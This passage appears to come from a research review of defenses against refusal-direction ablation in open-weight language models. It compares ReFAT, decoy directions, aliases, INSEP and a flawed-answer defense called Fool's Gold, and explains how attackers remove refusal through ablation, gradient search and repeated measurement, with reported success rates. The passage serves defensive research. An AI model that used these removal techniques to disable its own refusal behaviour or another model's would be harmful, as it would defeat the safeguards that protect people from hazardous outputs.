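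The choice of attack explains part of the gap. On Llama 3 8B, the same ReFAT model resisted standard ablation almost completely but offered almost no resistance to the automated search. Yu and colleagues tested several text attacks, but their only attack on the model's internals was ablation, similar to the ablation they used in training.

Some of the apparent resistance may also come from damage the attack did to the model. After one round of ablation, the ReFAT-trained Llama's conversation score fell from 7.37 to 2.46 out of 10. A model in that state can hardly give a useful harmful answer, so a success rate of 4.4% doesn't mean it refused the rest.

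Neither point explains why training would make a model easier to attack, as it seems to have done with Phi-4. The most likely reason is the implementation. Brugere and colleagues had no official code, so they rebuilt ReFAT from the paper and chose their own refusal data. Their version made Phi-4 refuse fewer harmless requests (4.3%, down from 10.3%). Other teams that trained or tested ReFAT on Llama 3 found that it made the model refuse more of them. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that the model answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 94.8%. The rebuilt version may have made some models more willing to comply with everything. Tuning the settings didn't fix the problem, since the best of 100 configurations on Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.398, still below the undefended model.

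ReFAT's composite score also depends on how the results are averaged. It is low partly because several attacks hardly worked on the undefended models, which raised the baseline. Judged by the most damaging attack, ReFAT beat the undefended model on seven of eight models, though usually by a small margin. This implementation did worse than no defense on average across these five attacks, but that doesn't establish that the method does so in general.

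### Does hiding the signal protect refusal?

A model that still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must carry information that distinguishes them. The later layers compute the decision from the activations, however a defense has changed the average activations. Anyone with the weights can run those layers and use gradients to search for changes that stop refusal. This search doesn't require subtracting averages, so disguising them gives no direct protection against it.

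Decoys and aliases mostly defeat one way of estimating the direction. Both are designed to keep the original refusal mechanism working, so an attacker can still disable it. Attacks on the decoys succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker measured repeatedly, so much of the decoys' protection had depended on the attacker measuring only once. In the same paper, attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a rotated refusal direction, a disguise somewhat like an alias, once the attacker measured again.

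INSEP has passed harder tests, including ablation of the best linear separator. But it also seems to protect mainly where it was trained. The standard version reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. When attackers of Llama 3.2 1B could choose among the last five tokens, the worst-case harm score was 0.328, and training on all five positions lowered it to 0.133. Ablating several local directions at once, which doesn't rely on the difference in means, was the most damaging attack on four of the eight models.

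A gradient search on the defended model would be more informative, as it was when Coalson and Hong tried one on DeepRefusal. The developer knows the original model's refusal direction, even if the attacker can't find it, and could also ablate that direction from the defended model. If the model then stopped refusing, the defense would only have hidden the signal. If it still refused, refusal would no longer depend on that direction, though it might depend on another.

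Hiding the refusal signal can still be worthwhile if it defeats the simplest attacks, because most people who remove refusal use published methods rather than inventing their own. The protection lasts only until someone publishes a better way to estimate the signal, and the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal, and trains the model so that ablation triggers fluent answers with a critical error. In a harmless demonstration, he trained Qwen3 14B to produce a marker phrase while a simulated ablation was active. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies from the intact model and 99.98% after a real ablation. The developer needs a good enough simulation of the attack for this defense, but not a full explanation of refusal.

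Seven of eight models met the criteria Russinovich set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw after ablation, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defense. The errors aren't visibly marked, so an attacker who can't check the answers has little reason to trust any of them. Combining many replies recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The defense does nothing against text jailbreaks, which leave the weights intact, and, like aliases, it fails if the original weights are public.
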